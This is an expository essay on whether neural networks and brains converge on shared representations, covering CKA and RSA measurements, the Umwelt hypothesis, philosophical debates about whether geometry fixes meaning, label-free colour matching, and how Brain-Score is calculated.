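In this idealised world, history is a series of separate events, and each event has exactly one photograph and one caption, which belong to no other event. A learner receives two photographs and has to judge whether their events happened close together in time. To do this as well as possible, it needs a representation $f$ in which, for photographs $a$ and $b$,

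$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur close together and $c$ is a constant. Suppose that snow makes up 10% of events and sledges 2%. If they were unrelated, a nearby pair would consist of a sledge and then snow 0.2% of the time. If the true figure is 1.5%, the ratio is 7.5 and its logarithm is 2.0.

A second learner does the same with captions. Because photographs and captions both match events one to one, the probabilities are the same, so the two learners learn the same table of inner products, apart from the constant. Centring removes the constant, so linear CKA between them is 1, though their axes can still differ by any rotation.

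The argument depends on the one-to-one match. Suppose cars make up 20% of events and occur near snow half as often as chance would predict, which gives a logarithm of −0.7. If the captions use "vehicle" for both sledges and cars, the caption learner has a single value of about 0.1 for vehicles and snow, while the photograph learner has 2.0 for sledges and −0.7 for cars.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that images and text don't carry all the same information. For example, a picture can't easily convey a belief in free speech, and a sentence can't convey everything about watching a solar eclipse. They suggest that the information shared by both kinds of data limits how closely representations can agree, and they found that more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision networks. Little seems to be lost with colour, since learning which colours occur together in text gave roughly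 the same arrangement as learning this from images, and both resembled the arrangement that people perceive.

*Reality* is also a vague end point for convergence. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations of different modalities align, but objects that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so networks cannot converge to it. The table of logarithms answers this objection for the idealised world. But that table depends on how close in time two events must be to count as a pair, so learners with windows of one second and one day would arrive at different tables for the same world.

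### Dimensions that networks share with brains

Several groups have made similar claims about brains. In 2024 Eghbal Hosseini, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues selected sentences and images on which a set of networks agreed strongly, and others on which they disagreed. The networks matched human brain responses better on the inputs they agreed about. Hosseini and colleagues concluded that networks resemble brains because high-performing networks and brains converge on the same representations.

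Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined this idea one dimension at a time. They split the activity of dozens of vision networks into more than 200,000 principal components. For each component, they measured how well the other networks could predict it, which they call its universality, and how well brain scans could predict it. The scans came from eight people who had seen the same 872 photographs. Most components scored near zero on both measures, but a small minority scored high on both, whether the networks differed in starting weights, architecture or training task.

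In the three sets of trained networks, the two scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.68, partly because universal components tend to be those with the most variance. When Chen and Bonner controlled for each component's rank by variance, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40. Untrained networks also shared components with each other, but brain scans predicted those components much less well, so image statistics and random weights alone do not explain the match.

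Chen and Bonner then reduced each network to its ten most universal components, or even five, and its RSA score with visual cortex stayed about the same or rose slightly. They take this as evidence that artificial and biological vision share a common core. The result also shows that RSA reveals little about the rest of a network, since five components can produce the whole score. They also stress that universality is relative to the networks compared. If someone trained many networks to count red pixels, that count would be universal among them.

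Larger surveys have had similar results. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 models and found that those with more universal dimensions predicted activity in macaque inferior temporal cortex more accurately, with a correlation of 0.74. *Alignment between Brains and AI* compared 630 models with scans of people looking at photographs. Models that performed better in their own modality matched the brain more closely, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models.

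Vision and language models do not match the same parts of the brain. *Convergent Transformations of Visual Representation in Brains and Models* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) measured the geometry of responses in many brain regions as people viewed scenes. Vision models matched best the regions where different people also matched each other, and a simple curve relating the two kinds of match explained 94% of the variation between regions. Some of that fit may reflect data quality, because noisy recordings in a region would lower both. Language models given captions of the scenes matched mainly one group of regions, involved in perceiving motion and social situations. Their scores in the classical visual areas were near zero or negative. If both kinds of model had reached one representation, they should have matched the same regions.

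Simony, Grossman and Malach (2024), in *Brain-machine convergent evolution*, defend a more modest use of convergence, arguing that parallels between brains and artificial networks are informative because the two are so different. If systems that differ in materials, wiring and learning share a trait, the demands of the task are a likely explanation. Their example is grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal reaches any point of a regular grid in space. The paper shows that these cells could serve as building blocks for a compressed description, much as the JPEG format builds a picture from standard patterns.

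A shared trait can reveal what one task demands even if the systems differ in most other ways, so this inference doesn't require a single end point. But the task must be the main thing the systems have in common. In an article from Weizmann USA, Malach compares the similarity between face codes in brains and networks to the similarity between the wings of aeroplanes and animals. But early aeroplane designers studied birds, and the designers of image networks borrowed ideas from the visual cortex, so neither pair developed fully independently.

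### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the agreement between images and text holds in a larger collection. In a pool of 1,024 varied pictures, a car may have the same neighbours in a vision network and a language model because the pool contains few other vehicles. With millions of candidates, its nearest neighbours in the vision network can be cars in the same pose, while those in the language model are captions about the same model of car.

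They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures as the starting points but enlarged the pool of possible neighbours, first to a million and then to 15 million.

| Neighbours compared | Agreement with 1,024 candidates | Agreement with 15 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Nearest 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

The measure does not make this collapse inevitable, because pairs of networks with the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged pools. Most of the remaining image-text matches that Koepke and colleagues inspected were near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

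When the comparison used the nearest 1% of the pool instead of a fixed number of neighbours, agreement between images and text stayed stable as the pool grew. The original score used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it measured agreement about broad neighbourhoods.

Short captions could explain the missing detail, so Koepke and colleagues used Google's Gemini to write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet pictures. Longer captions increased the agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Image and text networks then reached 83–92% of the CKA between two vision networks, but only 51–58% of the RSA. Their RSA peaked at 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three largest directions of each representation, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Much of the agreement therefore concerns a few broad divisions.

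Image and text representations share some detail as well as broad outlines. Within single ImageNet categories, RSA between images and text was 77–85% of the level for vision networks. Moderate differences in distances are enough to change which ten pictures out of 15 million are nearest. The collapse shows that these networks' representations differ, but not that they differ in every fine detail.

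A defender can reply that the hypothesis predicts eventual convergence, which current networks have not reached. Koepke and colleagues therefore repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, including recent ones. Among the newer models, those with higher scores on tests of science, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic no longer had representations more similar to those of the vision network DINOv2. The old trend partly continued for tests of text prediction and common sense. The vision network was always a version of DINOv2, so the plateau might be partly due to a limit of that network. Nobody has yet tested what happens when language and vision models improve together.

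### Correcting for the size of the networks

Larger networks can also get higher scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, trace this to width and depth. Width is the number of units in a layer. For two tables of independent random numbers, each with $n$ inputs and $d$ units, linear CKA should be 0 but is about

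$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs, this baseline is 0.11 for 128 units and 0.80 for 4,096. Activity in real networks is concentrated in fewer directions, which lowers the baseline but does not remove it. Deeper networks also have more chances of a high score, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 48 layers have 2,304.

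Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by permutation. They shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the right pictures, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they find the threshold $\tau$ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time, and rescale the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

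A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. If the threshold is 0.40 or higher, the score becomes 0.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using the same kind of captioned pictures as Huh and colleagues. For each measure, they calculated how closely the agreement followed the language model's capability.

| Measure of agreement | Correlation with capability, uncorrected | After correction |
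|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Much of the apparent growth in global agreement therefore came from network size, but the growth in shared neighbours did not. After correction, a version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no agreement between networks on the distances between neighbours. Gröger and colleagues instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which inputs are near each other.

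"Near" is a loose term here, because they too used ten neighbours out of about a thousand. The result therefore supports convergence on the nearest 1%, the scale at which Koepke and colleagues also found stable agreement. Shuffling also tests only whether two systems are related at all, so the correction would not remove similarity that comes from a shared division into animals and vehicles, or from a confound that links pictures to their captions.

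### Shared constraints without a shared end point

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, explain why different systems' representations partly agree without assuming that they are converging on a single representation. *Umwelt* is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that humans can't see, but doesn't see red. On this hypothesis, a system's senses, surroundings, goals and resources constrain what it represents, and two systems' representations agree to the extent that these constraints overlap. For an artificial network, the constraints include its architecture, training data and objective.

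| | One universal representation | Umwelt hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Why systems agree | They model the same world | They face overlapping constraints |
| What the differences are | Noise or incomplete learning | Often systematic, and useful to each system |
| Effect of more data and capacity | Differences shrink | Differences due to other constraints remain |
| Systems with very different senses and goals | Approach the same representation | Form separate clusters |

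Bosch and colleagues point to many systematic differences. Migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. Learning to read creates a specialised area in the human visual cortex. Most classically trained image networks rely on texture, while people rely more on shape. *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy* (2026) adds evidence from 394 twins that the environment people develop in affects their representations. These representations were less heritable than the spatial layout of activity in the cortex.

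The universal view in the table is stronger than the one some of its supporters hold. Huh and colleagues exempt special-purpose systems and accept that some information exists in only one modality. Chen and Bonner say that meaningful differences between networks remain. One question in a debate at CCN (2025), a computational neuroscience conference, was whether features that networks do not share must differ from the brain's. Chen and Bonner found very few components that were both specific to some networks and easy to predict from the brain, which favours the universal view.

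Some differences also look more like noise than adaptation. Chen and Bonner trained twenty networks with the same design, task and images, changing only the random starting weights. Most components were still idiosyncratic. Overlapping constraints can't explain why such similar systems differ so much, unless many solutions are equally good and chance determines which one a network learns.

The differences between images and text are better evidence for the Umwelt hypothesis. In Koepke and colleagues' tests, six language models ordered items within ImageNet categories similarly, with agreement of 0.94 to 0.98. The models therefore encode fine detail consistently but arrange it differently from vision networks, and noise would not produce that pattern. Information missing from the captions could still explain part of the gap, although lengthening them eventually stopped narrowing it.

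Bosch and colleagues also question how varied the compared systems are. People take the photographs, name the categories and choose the tasks, and common architectures borrow ideas from human vision. Networks trained on echolocation or smell, or with a body and a limited energy supply, would be a better test. If they developed the same dominant dimensions as today's vision networks, the case for a universal representation would be much stronger.

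For now, the tests support only limited convergence. Networks trained on human-made pictures and text tend to group inputs in broadly similar ways, and vision networks of different designs learn a small set of dominant dimensions also found in human visual cortex. Among the models that Huh and colleagues tested, the broad groupings became more similar as capability rose, but evidence that this trend continues in newer language models is mixed. The tests do not support the claim that image and text networks are approaching one complete geometry. The systems compared so far are also too similar to show whether a system with other senses and goals would form even the same broad groupings.

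## Does shared structure fix shared meaning?

Even if an image network and a language model arrived at the same geometry, they might represent different things. Philosophers use the word "content" for what a representation is about. One pattern of activity may stand for a dog and another for a wolf. A table of distances records how far apart these patterns are, but philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether it also determines what the patterns stand for.

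The geometric approach goes back to the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, who pointed out in 1970 that whatever represents a square in the brain need not be square. So they looked instead for a second-order isomorphism, a match between the relations among inner states and the relations among objects. For example, the inner state for a square should be more like the one for a rectangle than like the one for a flash of green light. In their experiment, people ranked all 105 pairs of fifteen US states by similarity of shape, once from the names alone and once from outlines. The two rankings agreed closely. RSA applies the same idea to neural activity.

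### Churchland's state spaces and the objection to them

The philosopher Paul Churchland built a theory of meaning on such relations. He treated each unit of a network as an axis, so that a pattern of activity is a point in a "state space", and held that the point's position determines its content. On this view, concepts with similar contents lie close together, which would explain, for instance, why people recognise a word faster after reading a related one.

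Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that two positions can be compared only if they are in the same space. Two people have different numbers of neurons with different connections, so their spaces have different axes. To say that "dog" has the same position in both, we must first establish that the axes mean the same thing. Fodor and Lepore call this "the old semantic identity problem back again", in a passage that Laakso and Cottrell quote in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998).

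One possible reply is that two people's concepts only need to be similar. *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) recounts Fodor's answer. Suppose two people have similar concepts of George Washington because they share many beliefs about him. If those beliefs are exactly the same in both people, the reply relies on the sameness of content it was meant to replace. If the beliefs are only similar, someone still has to explain what makes two beliefs similar.

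Fodor and Lepore also objected to holism, the view that the content of each thought depends on the content of all the others. If a thought's position relative to all the others determines its content, then learning something about light bulbs changes what a person means by "dog". Two people with different knowledge might never share a thought, which would make it hard to explain how they communicate.

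### Networks with different senses for colour

Laakso and Cottrell accepted that content depends on relations, but denied that this makes comparison impossible. They proposed ignoring the axes and treating points in two spaces as representing the same thing if they have the same distances to the other points in their own space. To measure this, they correlated the two lists of distances, which is effectively RSA. Kieval (2022) points out in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks* that Kriegeskorte and colleagues cited their work when introducing RSA ten years later.

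They tested the idea on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave the networks different codes for the same samples, to imitate species with different senses. Three codes described the light measured from a sample at twelve wavelengths, written as decimals, binary digits or bumps of activity spread over five inputs. The "sequential" code gave only the sample's number in the list, but a network could still learn the categories from these numbers because the list was sorted by colour. The table compares the codes first, then the networks' hidden layers, which are the units between input and output.

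| Networks compared | Correlation between the input codes | Correlation between the hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Same code, different starting weights | identical | above 0.87 |
| Decimals and bumps | nearly 1 | above 0.8 |
| Binary digits and either of these | about 0.6 | above 0.8 |
| Sequential code and the others | near 0 | lower; about 0.3 with decimals in a second experiment |

In the second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell also varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. Among networks with three or more that shared a code, similarity still averaged 0.934.

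The three light codes were already similar, which makes the agreement between codes less impressive. Only the sequential code really tests different senses, and it produced the weakest match, 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training. Much of the agreement elsewhere may also come from the division into five categories, as it can with dogs and cars.

A perfect match with the sequential code would have raised a harder problem, because a sequential network receives nothing about light. Sample 50 is a red, but if a blue had that number instead, the network would respond to it exactly as it had to the red. It seems wrong to say that the network's pattern for number 50 represents red, yet by Laakso and Cottrell's criterion it would have the same content as the pattern in a network that receives the light.

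Churchland welcomed the experiment in 1998 as an answer to Fodor and Lepore. They replied a year later that he had missed the point, according to the history in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, a supplement to the study by Dujmović and colleagues. They doubted that a measure for spaces with different axes would measure similarity of meaning, not that someone could find such a measure. One person might think of a dog as small in size and medium in speed, while another thinks of it as low in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog has the same position in both spaces, but the two people think different things about it.

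The supplement extends this objection to RSA. The networks that relied on one planted pixel had nearly the same geometry as networks that recognised objects in the ordinary way. Externalists, who hold that content depends partly on things outside the system, would say that activity in the two kinds of network means very different things.

Kieval describes a way to avoid holism by assigning content to clusters of points rather than to single positions. If photographs of dogs form a separate cluster in each of two networks, both clusters can stand for dogs even if the networks represent light bulbs differently. But the researcher needs the photographs to identify the dog cluster in each network.

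### Four ways to label a rectangle

The toy system A, whose four responses form a rectangle three wide and four high, shows why that knowledge matters. Suppose the inputs are squares that vary in size and shade, and a researcher has the table of distances but has lost the record of which square produced which row. A labelling $\pi$ fits the table if it leaves every distance unchanged:

$$D_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}=D_{ij}\quad\text{for all } i,j$$

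Four of the 24 possible labellings fit.

| Labelling | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | small dark | large dark | small light | large light |
| Sizes exchanged | large dark | small dark | large light | small light |
| Shades exchanged | small light | large light | small dark | large dark |
| Both exchanged | large light | small light | large dark | small dark |

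From the distances alone, the researcher has no reason to prefer one of these to another. RSA avoids the problem only because the experimenter knows which input evoked each pattern and lists the inputs in the same order for both systems. Laakso and Cottrell state this assumption when they say that they "label each representation by the stimulus that induced it". Each label records which input caused the pattern, and that information is not part of the geometry.

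More inputs can remove the ambiguity. Suppose a fifth square evokes a response of 1 from A's first unit and 0 from its second. Its distances to the other four points are 1, 2, 4.12 and 4.47. No other point has the same set of distances, so this set identifies the fifth point. Because the four distances all differ, they also identify the other points, and only one of the 120 possible labellings fits.

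### Matching concepts and colours without labels

Goldstone and Rogosky studied how well an observer could match concepts between two slightly different systems using only the relations among the concepts within each system. In their example, Joan and John know different things about mushrooms, and the observer tries to match Joan's concept of a mushroom with John's.

In their simulations, the concepts were random points on a plane. A second system was a copy of the first with each point shifted slightly at random. Their algorithm, ABSURDIST, received only the two tables of distances. It gives every possible pair of concepts a strength $C$, and raises the strength of a pair when its members have similar distances to other concepts that already seem to correspond. For two systems of $n$ concepts, the support for pairing $q$ with $x$ is

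$$R(q,x)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r\ne q}\ \sum_{y\ne x} e^{-|D(q,r)-D(x,y)|}\;C(r,y)$$

Competing pairs weaken each other, so that each concept usually ends up with one partner at most.

Larger systems were easier to match. When the typical shift was 0.3% of the plane's width, the algorithm found every correct pair in fewer than half of the runs with three concepts, but in 74% with five and 92% with fifteen, even though fifteen concepts can be paired in more than a trillion ways. But when the typical shift was 0.6%, the success rate for fifteen concepts fell to 17%, and real people's concepts surely differ by more than that.

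Giving the algorithm one correct pair helped it to match the other concepts. Without it, the algorithm correctly matched 31% of the fifteen concepts on average at the 0.6% level. If the hint had helped only with that pair, the figure would have risen to at most 35.6%, but it rose much more.

In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) tried label-free matching on human judgements. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of them probably with red–green deficiencies, to rate how different two colours looked. Each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 pairs, which were drawn from 93 colours, so the researchers pooled ratings from 128 people at a time and estimated one table of distances for each group of 128.

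They then looked for the matching $\Gamma$ between two groups that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\big)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

where $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the weight that links colour $i$ in one group to colour $k$ in the other. This is the Gromov–Wasserstein method, which Bertram and colleagues used to compare how networks organise their units. The search uses no labels. The researchers used the colours' identities only afterwards, to count how many matches were right. The table gives averages over twenty random pairs of groups.

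| Groups compared | Right colour ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical vision, both groups | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind, both groups | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical and colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

An ordinary RSA would have done little to predict that matching would fail between typical and colour-blind groups. In the pair shown in detail, the two tables correlated at 0.66. Reds and greens lie close together for the colour-blind groups, and this local difference was probably enough to disrupt the whole matching. In simulations where the tables all correlated at about 0.7, matching ranged from chance to nearly perfect.

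An earlier paper by the same team, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024), compared the human ratings with ratings from language models. The models rated the same colours from their HEX codes, the short text codes that web designers use. The team averaged the human ratings across all 426 people with typical vision.

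| Compared with people with typical vision | RSA, with labels | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB, a standard mathematical colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |

LAB has a higher RSA score than GPT-3.5 but a lower matching rate, so the two methods measure different things. The 51% between human groups comes from much smaller, noisier pools of ratings than GPT-4's 91.4%, so the gap does not mean that GPT-4 resembles people more than they resemble each other. Label-free matching can also link vision models with language models. In small tests of this kind, Schnaus (2025) found that a model's pre-training, its initial training on a large dataset, affected accuracy more than its size did.

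Successful matching shows that the table of colours has no near-symmetry like the rectangle's. If swapping reds and greens left the distances almost unchanged, the search would sometimes have settled on the swapped version and mismatched most colours, but all twenty pairs of typical groups scored well above chance. This bears on the old puzzle of whether one person's red could be another's green without anyone noticing. A simple swap of the two experiences would change the similarities among colours, so it should show up in people's judgements.

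This conclusion holds for groups, and pooling their ratings could hide a few unusual people. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching two individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each. They say that matching structure is necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences, and they do not infer from GPT-4's result that it experiences colour. The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, objects to a similar inference from shared structure because someone who sees red differently might see every other colour differently too, while all the relations between colours stayed the same.

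A match between two conceptual systems is similarly limited as evidence of meaning. Goldstone and Rogosky stress that their algorithm can pair Joan's mushroom concept with John's without connecting either to any mushroom. An observer can use the resulting translation to learn what a concept means only if they already understand one of the two systems.

### Causes, history and use

Many philosophers therefore think that content needs something besides structure. Roskies (2021), in *Representational similarity analysis in neuroimaging*, describes three main kinds of theory of content. In causal theories, a pattern's content depends on what causes it. In teleological theories, it depends on the function the pattern acquired through evolution or learning. In structural theories, it depends on a resemblance between the relations among patterns and the relations among the things they represent.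 Roskies adds that a representation must have a function in the system, be used by it, and be able to be wrong.

These theories can disagree about what a unit's activity means even when RSA is perfect. In system A, the first unit responds with 0 to small squares and 3 to large ones. System F is the same, except that its first unit responds with 3 to small squares and 0 to large ones. RSA between A and F is 1, because this swap leaves the distances between responses unchanged. Now suppose that each system controls a robot hand, which opens wide when the first unit is active. A picks up large squares successfully, but F opens its hand wide for small ones. On a simple causal theory, activity in F's first unit means "small", because small squares cause it. On a teleological theory, it means "large" if its function is to prepare the hand for large objects, and F therefore misrepresents every square.

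Roskies finds that RSA on brain scans meets her conditions only partly. RSA can show that an area carries information, but not that later stages of processing use it. The content researchers ascribe to the area also depends on what they compare it with. If the distances between the area's activity patterns match those in a table of animal families, they may say it represents animal families. But a table of how dangerous the animals are might fit equally well if dangerous animals tend to be related. Roskies acknowledges that RSA can't rule out another interpretation with the same geometry, and she calls what it finds "provisional representations".

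Roskies is more optimistic where the geometry is tied to behaviour. Ian Charest and colleagues reported in 2014 that differences between people's geometries for familiar objects predicted differences in how those people judged the objects' similarity. This correlation doesn't prove that the brain uses the geometry, but it makes that more plausible. Roskies also explains how a scan could reveal an error. Suppose part of the cortex arranges animals by how dangerous they are, and a mouse evokes a pattern close to those for lions and bears. If the person also runs away from the mouse, a researcher has good reason to say that the brain misrepresents it as dangerous. That diagnosis relies on the distances, the behaviour and the fact that mice are harmless.

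The philosopher Nicholas Shea combines several of these ideas in his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*. On his account, a correspondence between inner structure and the world contributes to content only if the system uses it to do its task. His best-known example is the rat's place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other, and there is evidence that rats use these links to plan routes. If they do, the links represent which places are close together because the rat relies on them for planning.

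By this standard, the distances in an RSA table bear on content only if they affect how the system works. They may do so if the next stage treats nearby patterns alike, but researchers need to alter the activity to find out whether it does.

Teleological theories also offer the most coherent reading of "semantic homology", the claim that two representations share a meaning because of a shared origin or role. If humans and monkeys inherited a brain area together with its function, the inheritance could help explain why its patterns have the same content in both. Common descent would not be enough to establish shared content, because an inherited part can take on a new function. It would not be necessary either, since an artificial network can acquire a similar function through training.

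### Can a rich enough structure do it alone?

Structuralists can reply that small examples such as the rectangle are misleading, because a rich enough structure fits the world in only one way. The computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defended this kind of view in 1991, when Lenat was building Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge. They claimed that if someone replaced all its terms with codes such as G001 and G002, people could still work out what each code meant, and that this would become easier as the database grew. Goldstone and Rogosky's simulations support the claim about size, at least when the two systems differ very little.

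However, Lenat and Feigenbaum would reconstruct the terms "using our knowledge of the world", so they would be matching the codes to concepts that already have meaning for them. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the problem with a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. The dictionary has plenty of structure, but this person has nothing to match it to.

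Even if only one labelling fits, it is unique only among the candidates considered. The five-point figure fits the five squares in only one way, but it would fit five villages laid out in the same shape equally well. People readily find such matches between unrelated subjects. Liu and Lupyan report in *Cross-domain semantic alignment* that people pair doctors with pianos and nurses with violins.

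The structuralist's best answer is to add more relations. Squares and villages relate differently to sounds, tools and actions, so a system that also represents those relations has fewer rival interpretations. Kawakita and colleagues likewise expect that more relations, including those between the senses, would characterise an experience more uniquely. A structure as rich as a human mind's might leave no serious rival interpretation, but no one has shown this, and the distances among a hundred pictures are a tiny part of such a structure.

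Hilary Putnam's 1973 "twin earth" argument challenges the idea that inner structure, however rich, fixes meaning. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, which he called XYZ. A person on Earth and an exact duplicate there would have the same inner states when thinking about what they call water, but one would be thinking about H₂O and the other about XYZ. A structuralist can answer that the two share the kind of content that explains their behaviour, and differ only in what their words refer to. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "meaning" should cover. But researchers who say that an area of cortex represents faces are making a claim about things in the world, and that claim requires a link between the area's activity and actual faces.

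Goldstone and Rogosky think structure and outside links can be used together. When they gave their algorithm both the distances between concepts and some direct information about what each concept was like, it matched two systems better than with either alone.

Researchers who compare a network with visual cortex also have both, because they know which photograph evoked each pattern. But this links each pattern only to a whole photograph, not to the features that either system represents.

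## What a brain-score measures

Many researchers ask only how well a network predicts brain recordings, leaving aside what a pattern stands for. They fit an encoding model and reduce its accuracy to a single number, the brain-score. This score depends only partly on how closely the network resembles a brain. It also depends on the recordings, the fitted weights and several choices of method.

### From recordings to one number

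*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of the calculation. It used recordings from monkeys that saw 2,560 images for a tenth of a second each. Every image showed one object pasted onto a random natural background. The recordings came from 88 sites in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, and 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex.

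A typical calculation today has seven steps:

1. Choose the layer of the network to compare with the brain area, usually the one that predicts it best.
2. For each recording site, fit a regularised regression that predicts the site's responses from the layer's activations.
3. Use the fitted weights to predict the responses to images left out of the fit.
4. Correlate the predicted responses with the measured ones.
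5. Divide the correlation by the site's noise ceiling.
6. Take the median over the sites.
7. Average over benchmarks, each of which is a set of recordings with its own procedure.

If $r_{bi}$ is the correlation for site $i$ in benchmark $b$, $c_{bi}$ is the noise ceiling, and there are $B$ benchmarks, then

$$\text{score}=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\ \operatorname*{median}_i\ \frac{r_{bi}}{c_{bi}}$$

Kubilius and colleagues fitted the weights on 90% of the images, tested them on the other 10%, and did this ten times with different images left out. To limit overfitting, they compressed the layer's activity to 1,000 principal components and then to the 25 weighted sums most useful for predicting the site.

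The noise ceiling allows for the fact that a site responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same image. No model can predict this variation from the image. Suppose that for one site the correlation in step 4 is 0.56. To estimate the ceiling, a researcher divides the presentations of each image into two halves, averages each half, and correlates the two sets of averages. Suppose the result is 0.47. The average over all presentations is less noisy than either half, and a standard correction gives its reliability:

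$$\frac{2\times0.47}{1+0.47}=0.64$$

This means that 64% of the variance in the site's averaged responses depends on the image and the rest is noise. A perfect model would explain that 64%, and its correlation with the data would be the square root:

$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_\eta^2/n}}=\sqrt{0.64}=0.80$$

Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance due to the images, $\sigma_\eta^2$ is the noise variance of one presentation, and $n$ is the number of presentations.

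| What the researcher reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, relative to the ceiling | 0.56 / 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Variance explained, relative to the ceiling | 0.56² / 0.64 | 0.49 |
| A mistake: correlation divided by reliability | 0.56 / 0.64 | 0.88 |

The first two rows describe the same result, and both conventions are in use. The third row mixes them, which is a mistake because reliability is the upper limit on the variance a model can explain, not on its correlation. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers often make this mistake.

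Taking the median hides sites that the network predicts poorly. If five sites score 0.10, 0.20, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, the median is 0.70 despite the two low scores. Procedures also vary, so two scores are comparable only if the same procedure produced both. Kubilius and colleagues, for example, reported the median correlation without dividing by a ceiling, while other researchers average over the sites.

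### The Brain-Score platform

The public benchmark Brain-Score, which began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT, is named after this calculation. In 2019 its total score was the mean of four parts, and only two, for V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, came from encoding models. The third part compared the network's mistakes with those of 1,472 people who chose which of two objects they had just seen. A network that made no mistakes could not get full marks on this part, because people make some. The fourth part compared how long the network and the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex took to identify an object's category.

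MIT and EPFL now develop the platform together. MIT Quest's *Brain-Score* describes how researchers upload models of vision or language and compare them with brain activity and human choices across dozens of datasets. Other laboratories can add data, measures and benchmarks through plugins, and experimenters can use the models to plan new studies. BERG's *BrainScore vision* describes a separate toolkit that offers hundreds of the platform's vision models for simulating brain responses.

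The platform's website lists critical work alongside studies that use the platform. One entry from August 2026 is a conference paper by Marin Dujmović and colleagues. According to its title, networks that do well on a Brain-Score benchmark for Gestalt perception (the grouping of parts into wholes) do not support human-like Gestalt processing.

Averaging such different tests can hide differences between networks. A network that scores 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on the four parts has the same average as one that scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. This matters more when the parts don't rise and fall together, and Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How aligned are different alignment metrics?*, found quite low correlations between neural and behavioural scores in the platform's vision data. The average therefore depends heavily on which tests it includes and how much weight each one gets.

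### Brain-scores, geometry and mechanism

A brain-score requires fitting a map and using it to predict held-out responses. RSA and CKA do neither, so a match in geometry is not a high brain-score, though researchers sometimes treat it as one. In the earlier example with dogs and cars, CKA was 0.99, but regression from one system to the other predicts the first unit perfectly and the second not at all. If those two units are the recording sites, the median score is 0.5.

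The same applies to a single shared motif, meaning a feature of design or behaviour such as feedback connections or units that respond to one direction of motion. The fly model Flyvision reproduces the direction preferences of real cells, but this is not evidence that it would do well on Brain-Score. Those benchmarks use other species and stimuli, so finding out would require testing Flyvision on them.

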